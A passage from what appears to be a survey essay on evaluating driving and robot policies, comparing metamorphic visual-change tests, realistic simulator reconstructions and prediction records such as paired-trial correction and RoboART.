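|---|---|---|---|---|---|
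| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Rwightman was the most consistent of the three, although the other two had ranked above it in the public competition they were built for. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown this difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it has no memory of earlier images. But Autumn also works from the apparent motion between frames, and translating each frame separately can disturb that motion, so some of its failures may be due to flicker rather than rain.

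DeepRoad produces one rainy version of each image, but there are many kinds of rain. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) describes TACTIC, a system that searches for the kinds that cause the most driving errors. Its translator splits an image into a content code, which should hold the shape of the road, and a style code, which should hold the weather and light. TACTIC repeatedly makes a small change to a style code and keeps the change if the score improves. The score is higher when the steering changes more and when the image activates parts of the network that earlier tests had not reached.

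On one steering model, the rain styles that TACTIC found changed the steering by more than 10 degrees in 44 percent of images, compared with 7 percent for randomly chosen rain styles. The search took about 15 hours per style. One weakness of the search is that it also gives high scores to styles that change the steering by bending the road. Li, Pan and colleagues asked 34 people how realistic the images were and what weather they showed, but not whether the road had kept its shape.

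DeepRoad and TACTIC both used single-frame tests. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports closed-loop tests of four lane-keeping policies trained by imitation. A simulator computed the car's movements, while generated images replaced the simulated view of the road. Diffusion models redrew the scene in nine conditions, including autumn, desert, night and dust storm. One method edited the whole image from a written instruction. Another copied the road from the original and redrew only the surroundings. A third did the same, then made a final pass over the whole image to blend the parts. The diffusion models took roughly one to two seconds per image, so Baresi and colleagues trained a CycleGAN to imitate each method in each condition, which cut the time to 12 milliseconds.

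To catch images in which the road had changed, another network marked the road in each original image and its altered version. A filter discarded the altered image if the two road areas scored below 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Baresi and colleagues compared the filter with human judgement on 87 pairs of images. The filter passed 3 of the 23 altered images that people thought showed a different road, and rejected 16 of the 64 that people thought showed the same one.

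The tests produced 600 collisions and lane departures. Instruction editing accounted for 411 of them, although people rated its images the least realistic and the filter rejected about half of those images. If appearance should not matter, these failures still count as long as the road was intact. Retraining the policies on a mix of original and altered images reduced failures by an average of 35 percent in the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions. This supports the view, though the additional training alone may explain part of the improvement.

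A further trial tested InterFuser, a more capable driving system, in simulated city traffic. InterFuser ran 25 red lights and hit 3 vehicles on altered images, and did neither on the original ones. In this trial, the filter also compared the areas covered by traffic lights, vehicles, signs and pedestrians. It did not check the colour of the lights, so the CycleGAN may have caused some of the red-light violations by changing their colour.

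### Tests of game and robot policies in 2026

Gimitest is an open-source tool for several kinds of testing of reinforcement learning policies. It wraps around an environment and lets the tester change the state or the observation at every step. Gross and colleagues used it on a policy trained to balance a pole on a moving cart. They expected that a policy that succeeds from one starting position should also succeed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright, but found more than 100 violations. These tests changed the state, not the image, but a tester could also use the tool to alter images.

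In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language-action policies on two simulated robot arms. They changed each of 1,864 successful episodes in five ways, which gave 9,320 pairs. The robot's path should stay nearly the same when the brightness changes, an object is added away from the target, or a verb is replaced with a synonym. It should change when the instruction is replaced with its opposite or the target moves.

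They compared paths by the *Fréchet distance*, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. Added objects caused the most violations for most combinations of policy and task, while changes in brightness had a more moderate effect. Two experts then reviewed a sample of 192 failures. The metamorphic tests had caught collisions, jerky movements and needless detours in episodes that the simulator's check counted as successes because the object ended up in the right place.

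The cleanest evidence on visual changes comes from Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*. KAGE-Bench uses a platform game like that of Zelezetsky and colleagues and consists of 34 pairs of settings, one for training and one for evaluation. The settings in each pair differ in a single visual parameter, and the dynamics and reward are identical. If $\xi$ stands for the visual settings and $O_\xi(o\mid s)$ for the probability that state $s$ produces image $o$, then a policy $\pi$ that reacts only to the current image acts in each state according to

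$$\pi_\xi(a\mid s)=\sum_{o}\pi(a\mid o)\,O_\xi(o\mid s)$$

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that playing with altered images is equivalent to playing the original game with the policy $\pi_\xi$. Any loss of return must therefore come from changes in how the agent chooses actions in each state.

The policies were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and each experiment was repeated with ten random seeds. The table shows the average success rates for each kind of change.

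| What changed | Pairs | Success on training images | Success on altered images | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters (hue, brightness, noise and others) | 9 | 83% | 11% | 87% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 82% | 16% | 80% |
| Colour of the level's layout | 1 | 86% | 32% | 63% |
| Background | 10 | 90% | 42% | 53% |
| Distracting figures and shapes | 6 | 81% | 56% | 31% |
| Appearance of the player's figure | 5 | 76% | 60% | 21% |

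These figures use the best score each run reached at any point in training, so the final policy could do worse. The order of the rows is specific to this agent and these pairs, which Cherepanov and colleagues chose after a pilot study to include both mild and severe failures.

Return and distance can hide such failures. Image filters reduced the average distance covered by only 12 percent, but the figure must cover 490 of the roughly 500 units in an ideal run for the run to count as a success. Success rates can also mislead. A script that always pressed "right" and "jump" succeeded in 59 percent of runs without using the image. It would pass any test of visual consistency, but its return was far below that of the trained policies.

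Zelezetsky and colleagues formalise the principle by saying that a policy generalises visually if its visual generalisation gap $\Delta_{\mathrm{vis}}(\pi)$ is below a small number $\varepsilon$, which is a looser requirement than equal actions. They tested each of the three kinds of visual change in their game (background, look-alike figures and the player's own figure) separately, holding the game state fixed and measuring how the policy's internal representation of the image changed. In all three tests, at least 85 percent of the shift in the average representation lay along the ten directions in which the representation had varied most during training. Adding random noise along the main directions of variation during training raised the return on altered images by up to 20 percent, so the policies' sensitivity to appearance was at least partly a correctable flaw.

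### When a change of appearance matters to the task

The main objection to this view is that "irrelevant" is a judgement about the task, and the tester can get it wrong. Zelezetsky and colleagues assume that the best policy stays the same whatever the observation function. This is true of a policy with direct access to the state. But a policy that has only the image must choose the action with the highest expected value given what the image shows:

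$$a^*(o)=\arg\max_a\sum_s p(s\mid o)\,Q(s,a),\qquad p(s\mid o)\propto p(o\mid s)\,p(s)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A visual change alters $p(o\mid s)$, which can alter $p(s\mid o)$ and therefore the best action.

Suppose that driving on is worth 1 if the road is clear and −20 if there is an obstacle, and that stopping is worth 0. In daylight the image shows a clear road, so the car should drive on. After the tester darkens the image, the probability of an obstacle, given what the car can see, might be 0.1. Driving on is now worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 on average, so the car should stop. The road is still clear, so a metamorphic test that expects the same action in the same state would record this correct decision as a fault.

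Researchers disagree about how this view applies in practice. DeepRoad and TACTIC assume that snow should leave the steering angle nearly unchanged. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain because they change tyre grip and so may change the correct way to drive. In the robot tests by Valle and colleagues, the added object was 10 centimetres from the target, so some robots may have been right to keep further away from it.

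Even a small shift of the image can matter. Cherepanov and colleagues tried to make policies robust with several training methods that randomly crop or shift images, but the policies failed to learn the platform game. They attribute this failure to the loss of exact screen positions, which the policy needs to judge the distance to a cliff.

The objection is weaker when the tester can show that the altered image still contains the necessary information, for example by finding another policy that still succeeds on it. In KAGE-Bench, policies trained on a black background lost 99 percent of their success rate on purple, lime and indigo backgrounds, while policies trained on red, green and blue backgrounds lost only 19 percent on the same three. The altered images therefore contained enough information to play the game, and the first group's failure was a fault in those policies. The loss of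 success also did not match the amount of information removed. Shifting every hue by 180 degrees, which is almost completely reversible, reduced success by 99 percent, while making the image coarser, which discards detail, reduced it by 34 percent.

Another reply is to change the relation. A tester can require that a car not speed up when the scene gets darker, which allows caution but still catches recklessness. Valle and colleagues' relation for moved targets similarly requires the path to change by an amount within set bounds. Such rules are often easy to defend, but someone must decide for each one what good behaviour looks like in the new conditions. The more a tester relies on them, the more the method loses its original advantage of not needing the correct answer.

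### How much change to tolerate

Two slightly different steering angles can both be safe, so nearly every test of this kind needs a tolerance. A strict tolerance flags harmless differences, which someone then has to inspect, while a loose one misses real faults. The choice can determine the result, as in the DeepRoad tests, where raising the tolerance from 10 to 40 degrees cut Chauffeur's failures in snow from 4,839 to 653.

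DeepTest based its tolerance on the model's ordinary error. It compared the model's steering angle on each altered image with the human driver's angle for the original, and reported a fault if the squared error exceeded a set multiple of the model's average squared error on unaltered images. This avoids demanding more precision than the model normally has, but it requires a human steering angle for every original image.

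Valle and colleagues repeated their analysis with three tolerances. The table compares violations of the metamorphic relations with failures of the simulator's success check across all five kinds of change.

| Tolerance | Relation violated, success check passed | Both failed | Success check failed, relation satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3,527 | 3,655 | 640 |
| 0.2 m | 1,991 | 2,519 | 1,776 |
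| 0.3 m | 882 | 1,418 | 2,877 |

At the loosest tolerance, the relations missed two-thirds of the episodes in which the robot failed its task. At the strictest, they missed only 15 percent, but nearly half of the violations came from episodes in which the robot succeeded. Some of these violations were real faults, such as collisions, and others may have been harmless detours.

The overall violation rates of 77, 48 and 25 percent are weak evidence of how robust the policies are. Valle and colleagues set the three tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so they could expect rates of roughly 80, 50 and 20 percent for any set of policies. Comparisons between policies or between kinds of change at the same tolerance are more informative. To make the rates themselves meaningful, a tester could first run each policy several times on the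 unaltered images, measure how much its paths vary between runs, and count only larger differences as violations.

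## The view that test images must match the place of use

In a consistency test, any reaction to a harmless visual change counts as a fault. But an engineer choosing a policy for one particular kitchen only needs it to work there. If the table in that kitchen is always white, a candidate's failure at a purple table does not matter, and testing with a purple table could lead the engineer to reject the policy that would have worked best. On this view, a test can substitute for the original domain only if the policy processes the test images much as it processes the images it will receive in use.

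The case for realism rests on the fact that nobody can list in advance the visual differences to which a learned policy will react. Training can tie the policy's actions to anything in its images, including the shade of the robot's own arm. Let $R_i$ again be the success rate of policy $i$ in the original domain and $T_i$ its rate in the test, and let $d_i=R_i-T_i$ be the amount it loses in the test. For any two policies,

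$$T_i-T_j=(R_i-R_j)-(d_i-d_j)$$

If every policy's success rate falls by the same amount on the altered images, the ranking stays the same. The test reverses two policies if the better one's rate falls further than the other's by more than the true difference between them. The tester does not know the size of these drops but can try to keep them all small. If no policy's success rate changes by more than $\delta$ in either direction, the test correctly orders every pair whose true rates differ by more than $2\delta$. With a $\delta$ of 5 points, it will correctly order policies with true rates of 70 and 55 percent, but may reverse policies with true rates of 70 and 62 percent.

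### One matched scene against many varied ones

Li and colleagues used SIMPLER, their simulated copies of real robot setups, to compare two ways of handling the visual gap. Six of the policies, all trained by imitation, ran on a Google robot: RT-1 at three stages of training, the related policies RT-1-X and RT-2-X, and Octo-Base.

*Visual matching* starts with a frame from a video of the real robot at work. An image editor removes the arm and the movable objects and fills in what was behind them. The simulator then supplies a mask $M$, which is 1 wherever its own arm or objects appear and 0 elsewhere, and the policy receives the image

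$$I'=M\odot I_{\mathrm{sim}}+(1-M)\odot I_{\mathrm{real}}$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The arm and objects come from the simulator and everything else from the photograph. Li and colleagues found that a real background could be insufficient on its own, because the policies also reacted to the surfaces of the arm and objects. Where a simulated object looked wrong, they lined it up with a photograph of the real one and projected the photograph's colours onto it. They copied the arm's colours from videos. Because a real arm can change shade as it moves, they made four versions of it and averaged the results.

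In the rival method, *variant aggregation*, Li and colleagues made versions of a basic simulated scene with different backgrounds, lighting, table textures and numbers of surrounding objects, without trying to match the place of use. They scored each policy by its average success over all the versions. The idea comes from training on randomised images.

| Task | MMRV, matched | MMRV, varied | Pearson $r$, matched | Pearson $r$, varied |
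|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a can | 0.031 | 0.084 | 0.976 | 0.960 |
| Moving one object near another | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.855 | 0.887 |
| Opening and closing drawers | 0.027 | 0.235 | 0.942 | 0.486 |
| Average | 0.056 | 0.143 | 0.924 | 0.778 |

Matching did better on average, but most of its advantage came from the drawers. The two methods were about equally good on the task of moving objects. The MMRVs for the drawers are somewhat worse in the paper's detailed results, at 0.055 with matching and 0.321 with variation. Using these values would raise the averages to 0.066 and 0.172 without changing the conclusion.

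The drawer results also show how averaging over varied scenes can rank policies in the wrong order. On the real robot, the fully trained RT-1 succeeded in 87 percent of attempts and RT-2-X in 48 percent. Averaged over the varied scenes, their rates were 32 and 35 percent. RT-1 lost 55 points and RT-2-X only 13, which reversed a true difference of 39 points. In the matched scenes, the rates were 73 and 25 percent, so the order was right. Averaging cancels errors that go in both directions, but an unfamiliar appearance mostly lowers success rates, and it lowers them much more for some policies than for others.

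Li and colleagues also varied the simulated physics. With two less accurate settings for the arm's motion, MMRV on the can task rose from 0.031 to 0.070 and 0.100. It stayed at 0.031 when they varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams, along with the gripper's friction. For simple handling of rigid objects, the scene's appearance and the arm's response seem to matter more than the objects' exact physical properties. These results date from 2024, and when *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* compared five newer policies under visual changes, SIMPLER's rank correlation with a real arm was 0.7.

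### A prediction tested with gift paper

Octo-Base's success rate rose from 0 to 29.3 percent when the simulated arm changed colour, which shows how much a small visual mismatch can matter. A tester who had used only the original arm would have concluded that the policy could not pick up a can, although it did so in 29.3 percent of attempts on the real robot. RT-1-X's success rate varied less, staying between 51 and 65 percent across the arm colours.

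Li and colleagues predicted from these results that Octo-Base would also be more sensitive than RT-1-X to a change in the real arm. When they wrapped the arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3 percent to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76 to 52 percent.

The prediction was made before the trial and concerned a change that nobody had simulated, so it is better evidence than a correlation found afterwards. It is still a modest success, because the two policies lost similar amounts in percentage points. Octo-Base lost 29 points, which was its entire starting score, and RT-1-X lost 24, about a third of its score. RT-1-X also fell further than its simulated range of about 15 points suggested. With only two policies, a guess would have ranked them correctly half the time.

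Li and colleagues also ran a broader check, which compared drops in success in simulation and on a real robot after five kinds of change: background, lighting, surrounding objects, table texture and camera position. For two versions of RT-1, the simulated and real drops correlated at 0.83 and 0.97. New plain table colours reduced success by an average of 4 percent in reality and 2 percent in simulation, while new patterned tables reduced it by 25 and 24 percent. They ran the simulated tests in the basic scene used for variant aggregation, without matching it to photographs. A test may therefore need less realism to show which changes hurt a policy than to rank several policies.

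### Realistic to a person and realistic to a policy

People build the test images and judge them by eye, but a policy may react to different features. It could ignore an obviously crude background and still fail because of a tint too slight for people to notice. If so, making the images look more lifelike to people might not make the test more valid.

In an experiment directly relevant to this worry, Li and colleagues matched the background, the drawer and the arm separately and in several combinations, and ran three policies (RT-1 at two stages of training, and RT-1-X) on the drawer tasks.

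| Parts of the scene matched | MMRV | Average difference between simulated and real success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 27 points |
| Drawer | 0.087 | 27 points |
| Arm | 0.087 | 27 points |
| Drawer and arm | 0.087 | 33 points |
| Background | 0.087 | 20 points |
| Background and drawer | 0.142 | 25 points |
| Background, drawer and arm | 0.050 | 14 points |

Matching one or two parts of the image never improved the ranking of the policies, and adding a matched drawer to a real background made it worse. This happened even though a person would probably say that each matched part made the picture more realistic. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistencies between the parts, such as an obviously artificial arm in a photographed room, disturbed the policies.

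With only three policies, a single change in their order can change the MMRV a lot. The rise to 0.142 comes entirely from drawer opening, where the two versions of RT-1 tied at 44 percent in simulation but differed by 11 points on the real robot. Applying the MMRV formula to the printed success rates gives about 0.105, not 0.142. The last column is more reliable because it uses every policy's success rate on both tasks. It also shows that partial matching can hurt, since the difference grew from 27 to 33 points when the drawer and arm were matched but the background was not.

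The objection is right that a tester cannot judge an image by counting its realistic parts, or assume that an image that looks better to a person is a better test. But the same experiment supports the view that test images must match the place of use, since both measures were best when the whole scene matched. The view requires similarity as measured by the policy's behaviour, and human judgement is only a rough guide to that.

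### Translating a driving simulator's frames

Li and colleagues matched their scenes by hand. Unpaired image translation is a way to do this automatically, and Pahk, Shim and colleagues (2022) tested it in closed-loop driving in *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System in CARLA*. They reproduced a South Korean test track in the driving simulator CARLA and trained a model related to CycleGAN on 5,498 simulated frames and 6,929 camera images from the real track. The model altered each frame before the driving system received it. The driving system used a neural network trained on road images to mark the lane lines and a conventional controller to steer towards the middle of the lane, so it was not a policy trained end to end.

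With its default settings, the translator bent the lane lines and made all the frames look alike. Pahk and colleagues therefore tried several settings and kept the one that best preserved the edges in the lower part of the image, where the road is.

The translated frames were closer to the real ones by a standard image-quality metric, and the network marked lanes more accurately on them. Its accuracy was 82.9 percent on the original simulated frames, 84.9 percent on the translated ones and 89.7 percent on real images, so translation closed about 30 percent of the gap. The car completed every lap with translation and either 71 or 80 percent of laps without it (the paper gives both figures). When the car started away from the middle of the lane, it recovered from seven of ten positions with translation and four without.

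These results fit the argument for realism, because a network trained on real roads should work better on frames that resemble them. But Pahk and colleagues compared the simulated car's path with the centre line of the road rather than the real car's path. They showed that the simulated car drove better, but not that it drove more like the real one. If the real car drifts on a steep bend, a faithful test should make the simulated car drift there too.

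### Rebuilding the scene in three dimensions

SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only for a camera that stays still, and they leave out objects' shadows. Many newer policies also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which moves with every action. Researchers have turned to *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce a set of photographs or video frames, and can then draw the scene from new camera positions.

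Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, used this method for three tasks: packing a plush toy into a box, threading a rope through a clip, and pushing a T-shaped block into position. They tested four kinds of policy, all trained by imitation on real recordings only, at several stages of training.

They had scanned the scene with a phone, which records colours differently from the robot's cameras. To correct the colours, they took a picture with the robot's fixed camera and drew the simulated scene from the same position. They then fitted a quadratic function that converts the simulated colour $p$ of a pixel into a corrected colour:

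$$f(p)=f_0+f_1p+f_2p^2$$

The coefficients bring $f(p)$ as close as possible, over all pixels, to the colours in the robot's picture. Zhang, Sha and colleagues then measured the effect of omitting this correction. In a separate trial they kept the correction but made the physics less accurate by giving the toy and the rope uniform stiffness and changing the friction of the block.

| Simulator | Toy: MMRV / $r$ | Rope: MMRV / $r$ | Block: MMRV / $r$ |
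|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.076 / 0.944 | 0.174 / 0.901 | 0.108 / 0.915 |
| Without colour correction | 0.200 / 0.805 | 0.343 / 0.714 | 0.354 / 0.529 |
| With less accurate physics | 0.241 / 0.694 | 0.248 / 0.832 | 0.100 / 0.905 |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence for this view because their simulators differ only in colour. Correcting the colour improved both measures on every task, and for the rope and the block it mattered more than the physics. The correction also helps to define what counts as a match. The robot's cameras are of a type known to shift colours, so the correction aimed to reproduce the images the policy would receive, not the true colours of the room.

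Each of these policies had learned a task from only 39 to 60 demonstrations in one workspace, so little in its training would have made it robust to other colours. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that policies trained on much more varied data were still sensitive to how the test images looked. They rebuilt six real scenes from short videos using a form of Gaussian splatting, and tested several vision-language-action policies in the copies and on real robots. At first the simulated scores were too poorly correlated with the real ones to rank the policies accurately. Jain and colleagues suspect that the cause was small differences in lighting and missing shadows between objects, which a person might consider negligible.

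To find the source of the problem, Jain and colleagues replaced one part of a real trial at a time. In one test, the policy received real images while the real arm copied the movements of a simulated one. Performance did not drop. In the other, the policy received simulated images while the real arm carried out the policy's actions and the simulated arm followed. Performance fell by about 25 percent across three tasks. They conclude that the images were the main source of error. However, the objects in the second test were also simulated, so unrealistic contact between the gripper and the objects could explain part of the drop. They also ran both tests with only one policy.

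To remedy this, they adapted the policies to the simulator. They collected about 350 demonstrations in 15 other simulated scenes, then briefly trained each policy further on a mix of 10 percent simulated and 90 percent real data. None of these scenes or their objects appeared in the test. Afterward, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real performance averaged 0.9 across the six test scenes, with a low of 0.81. Too much of this training lowered the correlation again.

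Adaptation adjusts the policy to suit the test images, so realism matters less. After adaptation, even scenes without surface textures gave fairly good correlations, although Gaussian splatting still gave the best. However, the policy being tested is then not quite the original one. If the extra training also makes a policy more tolerant of changes in lighting, for instance, the test will miss a weakness that the original policy would show in use.

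Better reconstruction may make adaptation unnecessary. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically builds a simulated scene from one video, including estimates of each object's mass and friction. Across seven tasks and five types of policy, its scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 with real results and an MMRV of 0.018. In a comparison without fine-tuning for either simulator, its correlation was more than 0.59 higher than that of PolaRiS.

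It is harder to say how much of such an improvement comes from the images. In *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, Verma, Cilio and colleagues (2026) built two simulated copies of the same two-armed robot station from the same photographs and video. One copy used a method based on PolaRiS, and the other used their own methods for the objects and the background. They ran two policies on five tasks in each copy and compared the average scores with real trials. The average error was 17.5 percentage points with the PolaRiS-style copy and 7.0 with their own. The correlations with real scores were 0.51 and 0.90, but with only ten combinations of task and policy, the difference in correlation could be due to chance.

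The two copies differed in much more than appearance. In the PolaRiS-style copy, for example, the physics engine treated the hollow of a bowl as solid, although the bowl looked hollow in the image. Verma and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement to the whole reconstruction rather than to any one part. They work for the company whose methods did better, and they built the competing copy themselves. However, an outside firm ran and graded the real trials.

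### When there is no single place to match

Developers can match test images to the place of use only if they know where that is. A factory can scan the one station where its robot will work, but the maker of a household robot cannot scan every customer's kitchen. Testing on a perfect copy of one kitchen would provide little evidence about performance in the others, and a developer who tuned a policy against that copy might raise the policy's score without improving its performance anywhere else.

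For this reason, *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) instead describes a simulator that covers one task at a time and automatically generates many different scenes, which makes it hard to tune a policy to the peculiarities of any one scene. This resembles the variant aggregation that did worse in SIMPLER, but SIMPLER's varied scenes had to predict success in one known setting, whereas a household robot will meet many. The collection of test scenes for such a robot has to resemble the range of homes, including how common each kind is. A simulator that draws kitchens at random meets that requirement only if its kitchens vary in the ways that real ones do.

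## The view that a test is worth what it has predicted

A tester who copies a real kitchen in a simulator can sometimes check whether the simulated scores predict the real ones. If a test has ranked several policies correctly in the past, an engineer has a reason to rely on its next ranking, whatever its images look like. Photorealism doesn't provide that reason if nobody has compared the simulator's scores with real trials. On this view, realism and consistency matter only because they may help a test predict well, and the best evidence that it does is its record of past predictions.

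How realistic a test's images look can also be a poor guide to how well the test has predicted real results. *Physical Canvas* (2026) describes a video model for evaluating robot policies and compares two versions of it, using three kinds of imitation-trained policy on four tasks. Extra training on the state of the scene raised the average correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89. Some measures of how closely the generated frames matched real ones improved and others worsened, so a developer who compared the versions by picture quality could easily have missed the gain.

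In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions. On one benchmark they cite, the models that produced the best-looking videos were not the most useful for tasks such as evaluating policies. Reinforcement learning researchers had already named this problem *objective mismatch*, meaning that the model that predicts observations most accurately may not lead to the best decisions.

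### What a good record requires

The basic evidence is a set of paired trials. The tester creates the same starting arrangement in the test and in the original domain, runs the policy in both, and notes both outcomes. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, show how a few such pairs can correct a large number of simulated runs. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the policy succeeds in real trial $i$ and 0 if it fails, and let $f_i$ be the outcome of the matching simulated trial. With $n$ pairs and $N$ further simulated runs, the estimate of the real success rate is

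$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated success rate, and the second corrects it by the average error in the pairs. If all the arrangements come from the same distribution, the simulated outcomes cancel on average and leave the true success rate, even if the simulator is badly biased.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 24 of 40 real trials (60 percent), in 16 of the 40 matching simulated trials (40 percent), and in 45 percent of 1,000 further simulated runs. Adding the 20-point difference between the real and matching simulated trials to 45 percent gives an estimate of 65 percent. This is higher than the real rate of 60 percent because the policy did worse in the 40 matching simulated trials than in the further runs, which suggests that those 40 arrangements were slightly harder than average.

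The precision of the estimate depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes. When $N$ is large, the variance of the estimate is close to the variance of $Y-f$ divided by $n$, whereas with real trials alone it is the variance of $Y$ divided by $n$. If all 16 simulated successes in the example matched real successes, the variance of $Y-f$ would be 0.16, compared with 0.24 for $Y$, and the 40 pairs would give about the same precision as 56 real trials. If the simulated outcomes were unrelated to the real ones, the variance of $Y-f$ would be 0.48, and the tester would get a more precise estimate from the real trials alone.

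Badithela and colleagues' full method, SureSim, computes confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. When they applied it to two imitation-trained policies, it reduced the number of real trials needed by 20 to 25 percent. In another case they describe, the simulator differed too much from reality to reduce the number at all. These reductions are modest compared with the correlations of 0.9 that many simulators achieve, because predicting which of several policies is better is easier than predicting whether one policy will succeed from one starting position.

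A record is also more convincing if the tester writes down the predictions before the real trials. Every test has adjustable settings, such as the colours of a simulated arm or the threshold for calling an image unusual. If the tester adjusts them until the scores match the real results, the match shows only that the settings can fit those results. Yu and colleagues recommend that testers register their pass marks in advance and keep some tasks and policies hidden until the final evaluation.

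They also ask developers to declare a "decision contract", which states the tasks, the kind of policy, the length of the episodes and the decision the scores will inform. Developers can still use a test that underestimates every policy by 20 points to pick the best one, but they can't use it to judge whether that policy is good enough to release, unless paired trials have revealed the error.

### Predicting failure from the first image

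In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) take this view about as far as it can go, because their method, RoboART, predicts success rates without running the policy. They designed it to find which changes in a robot's surroundings would make the robot fail. They tried it on two diffusion policies, which produce movements by removing noise in steps, much as a diffusion model produces an image. Both had learned to grasp objects by imitating more than 3,000 demonstrations from an automatic motion planner. The first, a hybrid, chose a single target position while the arm was far from any object and planned detailed movements only when close. The second planned detailed movements throughout. Each succeeded in about 65 percent of trials under ordinary conditions.

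RoboART starts with images from the first moment of ordinary episodes. An image editor changes them according to a written instruction, such as adding a black bin at the edge of the table without hiding anything. The editor produces four versions of each image, and a vision-language model selects the one that best fits the instruction or rejects all four. Majumdar and colleagues collected 100 edited images for each condition.

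The policy's own network then converts each image $o$ into an *embedding* $\phi(o)$, the list of numbers from which it would go on to compute its movements. RoboART compares this embedding with those of familiar images from training and averages the distance to the $k$ nearest:

$$s(o)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\mathrm{NN}_k(o)}\left(1-\frac{\phi(o)\cdot\phi(o_i)}{\|\phi(o)\|\,\|\phi(o_i)\|}\right)$$

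Here $\mathrm{NN}_k(o)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest familiar images. The term in brackets is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.

Next, RoboART sets a threshold $\tau$ using ordinary images that the policy did not see in training. It chooses $\tau$ so that the share of these images with a higher score equals the policy's ordinary failure rate, here about 35 percent. Finally, it counts the edited images that exceed the threshold and predicts the success rate under condition $c$ as

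$$\hat R_c=1-\alpha_c$$

where $\alpha_c$, the *anomaly rate*, is the share of edited images with $s(o)>\tau$. If 90 of the 100 images exceed the threshold, the predicted success rate is 10 percent.

The threshold makes this formula correct on average under ordinary conditions, but it may not be correct elsewhere. Even under ordinary conditions, the 35 percent of images that produce the most unusual responses in the network need not be the ones on which the policy fails. RoboART also never runs the policy on the edited scene. The network processes only one opening image, and no arm moves. The case for the formula therefore depends almost entirely on how well its predictions have matched real trials.

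Majumdar and colleagues compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real robot. They tested each policy at least 20 times in each of twelve conditions: three colours of lighting, three colours of table surface, four added objects, a person close to the table, and a different table height. Changing the table height also moves the objects relative to the camera, so it is not a purely visual change. Separately, they gave the anomaly detector real first images from the same trials instead of edited ones.

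| Images given to the detector | Hybrid policy: Spearman / mean error | Second policy: Spearman / mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 edited images per condition | 0.8 / 0.10 | 0.7 / 0.19 |
| About 20 real images per condition | 0.6 / 0.20 | 0.8 / 0.21 |

RoboART predicted some differences that are hard to guess. For example, it correctly predicted that changing the table's height would affect the hybrid policy much more than having a person close to the table. A person there made little difference, but changing the height by a few centimetres cut the policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, even though its training had included objects in many positions.

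Majumdar and colleagues describe even the larger mean error as roughly within the noise of 20 trials, which seems generous. With 20 trials per condition, chance alone would produce a mean error of at most about 0.09. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this experiment could show, but the second policy's error is twice as large.

The edited images had visible flaws. The editor changed the lighting without changing the shadows, and it altered the overhead and wrist images separately, so an added object could have a different shape in each. Yet predictions from real images were no better overall. The comparison is noisy because there were fewer real images, but it suggests that much of the error came from the assumption that unusual images lead to failure, not from poor editing. More realistic edits might therefore have improved the predictions very little.

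The choice of settings is a weaker point. Majumdar and colleagues used 3,000 familiar images and $k=5$ for the hybrid policy, but 500 images and $k=10$ for the other policy. Predictions for that second policy improved with fewer familiar images or a larger $k$. Someone with a new policy would have to choose these settings without real results to guide them, and might see larger errors.

They also used the predictions to decide what to teach the hybrid policy next. They collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the lowest predicted success, and further training on these raised real success there by a factor of two to seven. Success also rose by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and table, where they had collected no new demonstrations. Demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions might also have helped, so the improvement is only weak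 evidence that the predictions were useful.

### Running the policy inside a video model

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind evaluator that runs the policy for whole episodes. The team trained the video model Veo 2 further on robot recordings. The model takes the current images from a two-armed robot's four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, and generates the frames that should follow. The team used it to test several versions of a vision-language-action policy that had learned from demonstrations by human operators.

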